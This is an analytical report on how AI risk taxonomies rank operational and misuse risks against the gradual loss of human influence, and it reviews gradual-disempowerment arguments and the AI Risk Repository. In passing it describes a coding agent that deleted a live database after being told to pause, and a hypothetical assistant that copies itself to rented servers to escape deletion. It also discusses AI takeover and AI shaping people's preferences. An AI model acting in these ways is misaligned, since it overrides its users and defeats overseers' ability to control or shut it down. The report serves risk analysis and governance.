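# How AI risk taxonomies rank near-term operational and misuse risks against the long-run loss of human influence

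## What an AI risk taxonomy does, and what "near-term" and "long-run" mean

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI can cause harm into categories and defines each one. Governments, companies and researchers have written dozens of them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, has five categories: crime and other misuse, damage to the reliability of information, failures in critical systems, slow changes to society and to how people think, and catastrophe.

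People consult AI risk taxonomies when they decide what to test, regulate, insure or disclose first. The risks listed range from a bank's chatbot quoting the wrong fee, to a criminal cloning a voice, to the possibility that people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their part in them. How that slow harm ranks against the immediate ones depends on choices made at several stages, some of them easy to miss.

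### Sorting and ranking

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories but doesn't rank them by importance. To rank them, someone has to score each category and choose a rule for turning the scores into an order.

A risk's rank can depend heavily on the rule used to rank it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. When the 272 experts each picked the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24 AI risks, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 8th. When they rated the same list by how severe the harm would be over the next five years, that category came 20th. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since everyone voted on the top concerns but experts rated severity only for risks in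 their own field. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have cared about things that the severity scale does not measure.

The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the British government's Office for Product Safety & Standards, distinguishes risk assessment from risk evaluation. Risk assessment finds the level of risk from a particular source and puts it in a category. Risk evaluation combines that result with policy considerations, such as public perception, political concerns and the organisation's own aims. So two agencies could agree on every score and still publish different priorities, without either making a mistake.

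### Hazard, harm, likelihood and severity

Most of the vocabulary for scoring risks comes from product safety and engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury, illness, economic loss, or damage to property or the environment. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to harm, and severity is how bad the harm would be. The Office for Product Safety & Standards notes that severity can depend on whether, and how far, an injured person can recover, which matters a lot for harms that nobody can undo.

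Risk combines likelihood and severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and apply it to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the hazard is a language model whose answers are biased for or against some groups. An assessor turns this hazard into a risk by adding a severity ("critical", because such answers might lead to injuries to several people) and a likelihood.

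Touzet and colleagues use the distinction to criticise public attempts to estimate AI risk, which mostly measure what a model can do. They regard a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk itself. A model that can help design a virus harms nobody until somebody with a motive, materials and laboratory skill uses it, so an estimate of the risk has to account for those conditions too.

The simplest scoring rule multiplies likelihood by severity. Suppose one failure has a 1-in-10 chance each year of costing $1 million, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing $1 billion. Both have an expected cost of $100,000 a year, so the rule ranks them equal and can't determine which should come first. A regulator who wants above all to avoid disasters would choose the billion-dollar failure, while a manager with this year's budget to defend would probably start with the million-dollar one.

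### Four kinds of risk

Operational risk is the risk that an AI system fails, or that people run it badly, in ordinary use. The World Internet Conference gives a case from July 2025, when a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes.

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Since April 2025, for example, the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, hoping to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money.

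Loss of control means that one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is costly or impossible. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An example of loss of control would be an invoicing assistant that copies itself onto rented servers and goes on billing customers after its owner has deleted the original. The deleted database does not qualify, because the platform could still control the agent and added safeguards afterwards.

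Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their part in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and distinguished it from both deliberate misuse and the abrupt seizure of power that much earlier writing on AI risk describes. For example, a bank's loan officers might begin by checking an AI system's recommendations, then approve nearly all of them, then retire without being replaced. Ten years later, nobody at the bank could decide a loan without the system, and a rejected customer would have nobody to argue with. No single step would look like an accident or a crime. The worry is that the same thing could happen across employers, ministries and media at once, until people can't reverse it. Whether it would go that far is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?*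 (2026) critiques two versions of the scenario, including this one.

The related terms "passive loss of control" and "systemic risk" are easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for cases where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. This overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, although it shares a name with the quite different case of the runaway invoicing assistant. "Systemic risk" ordinarily means harm that arises from AI's wide use across society, but the EU's AI Act uses it for a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact. A legal duty to assess "systemic risk" therefore doesn't automatically include a duty to study slow social change.

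### What the words "near-term" and "long-run" run together

People commonly call operational failures and misuse near-term risks, and the loss of human influence a long-run risk. These labels combine several distinctions. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) identify four: how advanced the AI systems are, when the impacts arrive, how certain and well understood those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each varies along a spectrum.

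Writers mix these questions, sometimes within one definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to a 2017 guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which near-term issues are those that society is grappling with today, while long-term issues are those that arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI. This defines near-term by date and long-term by technology. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) follows the researcher Seth Baum in defining both terms by technology, so that long-term AI is "AI that has at least human-level general intelligence", even if it arrives next year.

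The muddle has produced at least one argument in which the two sides addressed different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem is and how much a given amount of effort today would reduce the risk. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas call the split between the near-term and long-term camps "fuzzy", but warn that it may become a self-fulfilling prophecy if people keep perceiving it.

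Four risks show how badly the two labels fit. The placings below are rough, and a reasonable person could move several of them.

| Risk | AI capabilities needed | When the impacts arrive | How certain | How extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Exist now | At once for the applicant; effects on a group may last for decades | High | Modest per case, larger if many employers use one tool |
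| AI-aided fraud | Exist now | At once | High | Mostly limited to the victim's losses, but with many victims |
| Engineered pathogen | Partly exist and are improving | Possibly within a few years, and then fast | Low | Very high |
| Gradual disempowerment | Exist now for the first steps; far more advanced for the end state | Over years or decades, and possibly for good | Low | Potentially as high as any |

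Only the fraud is at the near-term end of every column. The hiring tool starts there, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present-day algorithms could have long-lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. A definition of "long-term" that covers only advanced AI would exclude that question.

The pathogen is the most awkward case. It is a misuse risk, like fraud, and it could happen soon. The World Internet Conference cites a 2026 statement by an international group of experts who warn that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. But in how certain and how extreme it is, the pathogen is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to voice-cloning fraud. The argument that near-term risks should come first because the evidence for them is solid therefore supports ranking fraud highly, but not the pathogen.

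Gradual disempowerment would have long-run effects, but its first steps would use systems much like today's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it needs no sudden jump in capabilities, though the end state they describe depends on AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the long-lasting effects of near-to-medium-term technology had received too little study, and the early stages of disempowerment fall into that category.

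They acknowledge that the axes are not fully independent, since someone who cares most about extreme outcomes will usually have to accept more speculation. Still, it helps to keep the axes separate when reading a ranking. "Near-term" and "long-run" are most useful when they refer only to the timing of impacts, with certainty and extremity argued separately.

### Who uses taxonomies, and why they end up ranking

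Regulators use risk categories to assign duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets obligations for AI applications according to their level of risk. Researchers use categories to compare evidence and find gaps. Slattery and colleagues sorted most of the 1,725 risks documented in 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups, and the Delphi experts worked from their list.

Developers use risk categories to decide what to test and when to add safeguards, and their definition of risk can include a scoring rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64, based partly on how quickly it arrives. Other things being equal, a gradual hazard scores lower than a sudden one. Gradual disempowerment would therefore score lower for being slow, though it would not necessarily rank last, because permanence raises the score.

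Insurers use categories to define what they will pay for. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that one such exclusion already applies to thousands of commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for businesses against other people's claims. An insurer needs an identifiable loss and somebody to claim for it. A loss of influence spread across a whole society has neither, so insurers' categories presumably leave it out.

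All these users have limited money, staff and attention, so they usually rank the risks in a taxonomy. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing AI risk, argues that an organisation wastes scarce resources if it tries to eliminate every risk, and should direct them by the level of risk and the potential impact. It also cautions that a risk people cannot measure properly is not necessarily high or low, which bears directly on slow and diffuse harms.

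A ranking can use more than one criterion, though. The World Internet Conference compares situations by urgency and by potential consequences, without numerical thresholds, and matches each combination to a kind of response. Frequent but localised harms call for quick containment. Widespread harms that build up gradually call for long-term monitoring and early adjustment, provided that the window for intervention is long. That condition matters a lot for gradual disempowerment. Monitoring may well be enough if people could still correct course decades from now. But if the change becomes practically impossible to reverse much earlier, which is known as lock-in, a harm that looks distant could need action now.

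This report begins with how people could gradually lose influence and how strong the argument for that claim is. It then follows the ranking process in roughly the order people carry it out, from drawing the categories, through scoring them, to writing some of them into company policies and laws. Next it covers what AI companies tell investors, then what incident records count and what they miss. The rest of the report uses this material to assess the cases for and against ranking near-term harms higher, whether attention to one kind of risk comes at the other's expense, and what ranking the evidence supports.

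## How people could gradually lose influence, and how strong the argument is

The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on an explanation of why governments and markets serve ordinary people as well as they do. Kulveit and colleagues, who published it in January 2025, set it out in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems shape the future. At present they mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
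2. People keep these systems working for them partly by steering them, through votes and purchases, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both forms of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
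5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure to serve people in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift at the same time, people could become unable to command resources or influence events. In the extreme case they couldn't even feed or protect themselves.

### Why institutions need people

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that cares nothing for its citizens still needs them to grow food, staff offices, serve in the army and pay tax on their wages, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Citizens therefore get some of what they want without voting for it. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this influence, which comes from being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

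AI could remove the need for human workers. Once a machine does a job better or more cheaply, an employer who keeps people in it falls behind competitors. A freight company with human dispatchers might charge more and respond more slowly than an automated rival, and it could keep the dispatchers only as long as customers accepted that. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in government, culture and even social life.

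Elections might continue but have less influence over governments. A government obeys an election result partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers could refuse to cooperate if it didn't. If machines did the work of officials and soldiers, and taxes came from the profits of that machinery, a refusal would do the government little harm. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work a person can. It argues that AI that replaces labour weakens a society's incentive to care about people and entrenches whoever already holds power.

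### The economy

People influence the economy as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) near 60% and consumer spending's near 70%. The two figures largely cover the same money, first as income and then as spending, so adding them would count much of it twice.

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $60. They spend most of it on goods such as food and housing, so firms profit by supplying them. Now suppose firms automate until workers earn only $10. The other $50 goes to whoever owns or supplies the machines, and some of them will spend it on chips, power stations and more machines. A builder who used to build flats might build data centres instead, without deciding that flats matter less. If the owners like to spend, consumer spending could stay high, but it would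 follow the tastes of far fewer people.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has modelled how far this could go (Restrepo, 2025). He assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, and he distinguishes work that is essential for growth from work that isn't. In the model, machines take over all the essential work as computing power expands, though people may keep some of the rest. Output then grows with computing power, but human workers add a roughly fixed amount, so labour's share of GDP tends towards zero.

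Labour's share of income can collapse without anyone taking a pay cut. If wages and all other income each total $20 trillion, labour's share is half. If other income then grows to $1,980 trillion while wages stay the same, labour's share falls to 1%. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage settles at what the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. The model therefore supports the idea that people would lose nearly all the influence they have as workers, provided that AI can do all the work. It doesn't specify who owns the machines, and most of the economic objections start from that question.

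### The state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. They use as a precedent what political scientists call rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. They describe an end point where AI operates an efficient bureaucracy that citizens cannot direct.

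The influence of culture is harder to define. Ideas and habits spread from person to person, and ways of life that left people unable to work or feed themselves have tended to die out. Culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that constraint would disappear if AI did the producing. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds this part of the theory convincing, though he disagrees with much of the rest.

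AI could also change what people want. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit compares people living among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with her parents. The parents can usually change what the child wants, sometimes by manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences. Adults in that position would still freely choose what to buy and how to vote, but their preferences might come largely from the AI systems around them. Economists mostly treat preferences as given, so their models tend to leave this out.

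Losing influence in one of the three systems can also weaken people's influence in the others. For example, a law might require a human loan officer to approve every mortgage. Banks that profit from automated lending could lobby against it, while AI-written articles persuade voters that the rule is expensive and outdated. If the law were repealed, the banks would earn more and could spend it on lobbying against the next such law. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people might fail to coordinate even if they noticed what was happening. But voters who still held most of the wealth could use the same links to protect their position by funding politicians and media, so the links alone don't determine whether people lose influence.

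### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure necessities or defend themselves.

A reader of Leonard Dung's *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* complained that the word "disempowerment" covers both a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but live well and one of perpetual poverty and oppression. The first seemed acceptable to the reader, and more or less what to expect from AI. The reader thought the second would be much worse, and less likely. People could be better off with a much smaller share of income if the economy grew enough. For example, if their share fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew 200-fold, they would be twice as rich on average.

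Kulveit and colleagues point out that human flourishing uses a lot of the world's resources. Land that grows wheat could also hold solar panels for a data centre, and if buyers with 99% of the income wanted the panels, bread might become very expensive however fast people's money incomes grew. A government could prevent this with rules on land use, as long as people still controlled the government. Absolute disempowerment, in which people are actually deprived, would therefore require politics to fail as well as markets, so it is less certain than relative disempowerment. Relative disempowerment still matters to anyone who wants people to decide their own future, and people's comfort would last only as long as whoever controlled the other 99% of income allowed it.

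### Which claims rest on evidence

Parts of what the argument describes are already observable. Firms and governments depend on human work, companies turn money into political influence, and a social media company can earn more from a feed that its users regret scrolling through. Whether AI is replacing people in a particular job can also be studied empirically, although Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment among the research still to be done.

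The historical evidence is mixed on how much of people's good treatment comes from being needed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that pensioners vote and have working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them, but this would mean that votes and family loyalty provide some of the protection.

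The rest of the argument is conjecture, because no society has stopped needing its people. Nobody knows whether its institutions would drift away from what people want, or whether the drift would be permanent. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticises economists by calculating that a forecast relying on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding as a whole. The same reasoning applies to gradual disempowerment, which relies on six claims. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all six would be true about 26% of the time. They aren't independent, and some are close to certain, so 26% isn't an estimate of how likely the argument is to be right. But the final claim still deserves a good deal less confidence than the claim that labour's share of income will fall.

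### Many lesser harms that add up to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on AI have usually imagined such a catastrophe as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and converts the world's resources into them. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

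Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and disinformation from earlier years makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

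Almost everything in this story appears on ordinary lists of near-term harms, which is how the account connects them to the long run. A single voice-cloning scam costs its victim some money, but thousands of scams might also lead people to ignore genuine emergency calls, so that a blackout kills more people than it otherwise would have. An assessor who scores the scams and the blackout separately would miss this interaction. Kasirzadeh doesn't think that every social harm of AI has existential implications, though, so somebody would have to trace the connection for each one.

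Kasirzadeh's account ends in breakdown, whereas under gradual disempowerment people could lose influence while essential services still worked. The remedies also differ. Sturdier power grids and hospitals would help a great deal against accumulated fragility but do little for human influence. They might even reduce it if making a grid sturdier meant handing it over to AI.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections, neither of them completely. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. The second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms will combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic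 and calls for monitoring. Monitoring needs a threshold at which to act, however, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to other work. Kasirzadeh concludes only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, takes up the distinction and argues that a model of AI risk defended by three other philosophers must be more complicated to include slow mechanisms.

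### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts for including only reinforcing feedback, in which each change speeds up the next, and leaving out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows it down. People in these scenarios mostly watch while society slides towards disaster, which Jedlička finds hard to square with history.

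The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, US screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would take the same form everywhere, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

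Jedlička also thinks that if enough people believe an AI takeover of the economy is near, they may force governments to restrict AI well before one could happen. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". A forecast of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

Jedlička's criticism is a little overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and says it is still an open problem to tell when balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. The 2040 scenario includes protests and riots. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and give reasons they might not. But Jedlička is right that resistance in both accounts either fails or makes matters worse, and that neither account covers when it might succeed.

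The number of past revolts is only limited reassurance, because revolts can fail, as the Luddites' did. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that today's protests aren't large enough to halt the spread of AI. The British monarchy, which kept its ceremonies but lost its power, is a common comparison for what might happen to people in general. The kings who resisted hardest still lost their power. Charles I was beheaded, and James II fled the country.

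Resistance has a deeper problem as a safeguard, which is that it depends on people still being needed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If the studios could make films without writers, a writers' strike would save them money. So resistance should be strongest early on, while people still do most of the work, and should weaken just as the loss of influence becomes obvious. Jedlička's argument is therefore much stronger for the next several years than for the end state. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. The critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence through a rougher one.

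### Capital, taxes and comparative advantage

Economists have a simpler reply. Even if wages become trivial, people own the companies, and shareholders don't need to work in order to eat.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would be enough to preserve human influence in a competitive AI economy, even if people began by owning all of it and nothing violent happened. Millidge compares human owners to the landed aristocracy, who owned almost everything of value before the Industrial Revolution and then lost their dominance as new wealth came from factories. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute, since many aristocrats remained rich. It is also inexact, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people rather than to AI, and because a modern saver can buy shares in the new industry much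 more easily than an 18th-century earl could become a mill owner.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation without strong redistribution would greatly increase the influence of a few capital owners, while most people would lose theirs. Until now, production has required both workers and machines. Hammers, for example, lose value when there are too few people to use them, and this has limited how far owners could pull ahead. Full automation would remove that limit. Inequality would then keep rising, and the descendants of today's most patient AI investors could end up owning nearly everything.

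Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, asks why those few would keep it. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, the best returns will go to the systems that people have told to pursue them, and ownership will pass from people to AI. Kulveit makes the related point that owning a share usually means having a row in a database, which is worth something only because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Assuming that property will be secure therefore also means assuming that the state will go on protecting its owners.

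Still, the theory's defenders need to explain how the owners would lose their influence. In an online discussion of the work of Kulveit and colleagues, one reader asked for a plausible, step-by-step story in which power ends up with AI systems that no person endorses. Such a story would have to explain how shareholders lose their purchasing power and why no politician wins an election by promising to stop it. A co-author thought serious disempowerment was possible even without a global war or legal rights for AI, but expected AI rights to be the first barrier to fall. The co-author also valued the theory partly because gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't provide the step-by-step story the reader asked for.

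Governments could also tax the owners and share out the proceeds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate structure for AI agents, considers the objection that its proposal would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that the gains from automation have to go somewhere and that governments can direct some of them to people who lose their jobs. Other kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies.

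Redistribution can protect incomes without protecting influence. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* ranks the options by how much control citizens would get over the capital. A universal basic income ranks low because citizens receive money but can affect the companies it comes from only by voting. A sovereign wealth fund, through which a state invests on the public's behalf, gives them slightly more control. All of this depends on the state continuing to answer to its citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Redistribution is probably the best protection against poverty, but people would have to set it up while they still had the power to insist on it.

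The last economic objection is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. By the same logic, people would always have something to sell, even to AI systems that did everything better. Kulveit answers that this logic depends on the lawyer's time being scarce. A company can start another copy of an AI system whenever it needs one, so the secretary would have to compete with the price of a copy. Trade between people and AI could continue, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. It would be compatible with a wage 10,000 times below the legal minimum, or a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum were $10. At that wage, the trouble of dealing with a slow human worker could easily outweigh what the worker produced.

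### Whether aligned AI would protect people

In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one participant doubted that anything like gradual disempowerment could happen if every person had an AI system that reliably did what they wanted, provided that making AI obedient added little to its cost. Such a system could invest its owner's savings as well as any rival could, warn that a proposed law would reduce people's influence, and suggest what to do about it. Davidson similarly thinks that the convincing versions of the theory either involve misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people, and finds AI that actively seeks power much more worrying.

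Some people would ignore good advice. Another participant answered this with a calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Say an AI system with its own goals holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining long-run influence, while people hold 99% and spend only a tenth of that on the same thing. The AI system spends 1 unit against people's 9.9, which gives it about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. People lose some influence once, but the loss doesn't keep growing until they have none left.

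Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also by Mowshowitz, treats disempowerment as the expected outcome even with aligned AI. One reason is that many of the most important systems would work for institutions rather than for the people affected by their decisions. A bank's lending system, for example, can serve the bank faithfully when it turns down a customer. Another reason is competition. Christiano assumes in his calculation that people can act on advice without falling behind, but a firm that follows its AI's warning against automating management may lose its market to a firm that automates anyway.

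A participant in the discussion raised a subtler difficulty, called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. Someone who would rather not think about the distant future can have a perfectly obedient assistant and still lose influence. Developers could instead build AI that nudges its users towards wiser choices, but then the AI would be steering people. Kulveit replied that there is still no good answer, and would neither assume the problem away nor leave it for future AI systems to solve, though existing ones sometimes handle people's conflicting values surprisingly well.

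The outcome in which a few people stay in charge raises more than a question of terminology. If aligned AI protects whoever controls it, and few people control it, then most people lose their influence over the economy and the state much as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A dismissed loan officer would hardly notice whether a few people or nobody remained in control, but the difference would matter to a regulator, because a court can still order an owner with too much power to give it up.

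## How classifications sort risks, and where loss of influence ends up

Where gradual disempowerment appears in an AI risk taxonomy depends on how the taxonomy classifies risks. Taxonomies can classify risks by their cause, by the area of life they harm, by how AI leads to the harm, or by the area of government policy that would address them.

Two cases show how much the choice of scheme matters. In the first, a criminal clones a finance director's voice and persuades an accounts clerk to send $200,000 abroad. In the second, known as gradual disempowerment, AI slowly replaces people nearly everywhere, as with the bank's loan officers, until society can't reverse the change. Most schemes put the fraud in a single category, but they disagree about where gradual disempowerment belongs.

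### By cause

The AI Risk Repository is a database of 1,725 risks that researchers copied from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) found the frameworks through a systematic search and experts' suggestions, and classified the risks both by cause and by harm.

To classify a risk by cause, a coder records three things:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. A third option, "other", covers risks that arise from the two interacting, as well as unclear cases.
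- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing some goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after the AI system goes into use.

The fraud is easy to code as human, intentional and post-deployment. That is the most common combination in the repository, accounting for 18% of the risks.

Gradual disempowerment is clearly post-deployment, but its entity and intent are debatable. The bank's managers chose the system and the system turns customers down, so the best answer for entity is probably "other". The managers wanted cheaper lending and didn't expect a society that people can't steer, so the result is unintentional. It would arguably be intentional if a manager had read Kulveit and colleagues, believed them and automated anyway. Only 2% of the risks are classified as "other", unintentional and post-deployment.

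Another coder could reasonably classify a risk differently, because Slattery and colleagues code each risk as its original authors present it. "AI systems will disempower people" would count as a risk caused by AI, and "employers will hand their decisions to AI" as one caused by humans, though both sentences could describe the same bank. They acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

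The timing category refers to a stage in a product's life, so it doesn't separate near-term risks from long-run ones. A scam next week and a loss of human influence in 2060 would both count as post-deployment, as does 62% of the repository.

### By area of harm

The repository's second classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

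The fraud belongs in "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", whose definition includes impersonating a trusted person for money. This subdomain is numbered 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which matters when comparing figures from the two.

At least five subdomains cover part of gradual disempowerment, but none covers all of it. The last column of the table gives the share of the source documents that mention each subdomain.

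| Subdomain | The part it could cover | What its definition omits | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Loan officers stop making decisions | Whether people still have a hold on institutions | 34% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Owners of AI gain wealth and political weight | Outcomes in which no person is in charge | 41% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Employers need people's work less | What happens to a government's reasons for treating citizens well | 32% |
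| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Rivalry pushes AI into use too fast | Ordinary firms that automate to keep up | 21% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems deal with one another and adapt to what pays | The people whom those systems replace | 7% |

One could argue for adding 6.2, which covers job losses and inequality, and 6.5, which covers regulators who can't keep up.

The category of loss of human agency is mostly about individuals and how they feel, although it sounds like the natural place for gradual disempowerment. Slattery and colleagues define it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, and warn that the result may be "humans feeling disempowered", unable to direct their own lives or mentally weakened. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes gradual disempowerment as a process in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.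 Either can happen without the other. A person might feel entirely in charge of their own life in a country whose government no longer needs their work or taxes, or might let a chatbot choose their job and partner while elections work as well as ever.

In a longer description of the subdomain, Slattery and colleagues do mention organisations that hand control to AI in order to compete or cut costs. But the harms they name there are widespread job loss and a growing sense of helplessness, which leaves out the case where an electorate loses power without feeling helpless.

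The scheme's history probably explains its emphasis on individuals. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which already had a heading for human-computer interaction, and added or changed categories when risks didn't fit. Loss of human agency is under that heading, which suits the risk of a person relying too much on a chatbot but is an odd place for a claim about armies, tax revenue and elections.

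The subdomain on devaluation of human effort comes closer to the central mechanism. Its definition mentions AI "destabilizing economic and social systems that rely on human effort", which is nearly the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, but its longer description is mainly about copyright, artists' incomes and culture becoming more uniform. The definition of competitive dynamics is similarly narrow, covering AI developers and states that race one another. A bank that automates lending because its rival did so falls outside it, since the bank is only a customer of the companies in the race.

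### What the coders did with a real case

The repository's coding rule assigns a risk that spans several subdomains only to the most relevant one. One of the 74 documents, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), illustrates how this affects the classification of a slow loss of influence. It analyses six risks, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk.

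Slattery and colleagues list this document under only five subdomains. Weapons and cyberattacks share one, and environmental harm has its own. Geopolitical risk fits under competitive dynamics, and sudden loss of control fits under AI that pursues its own goals. Gradual loss of control almost certainly went under the fifth, loss of human agency.

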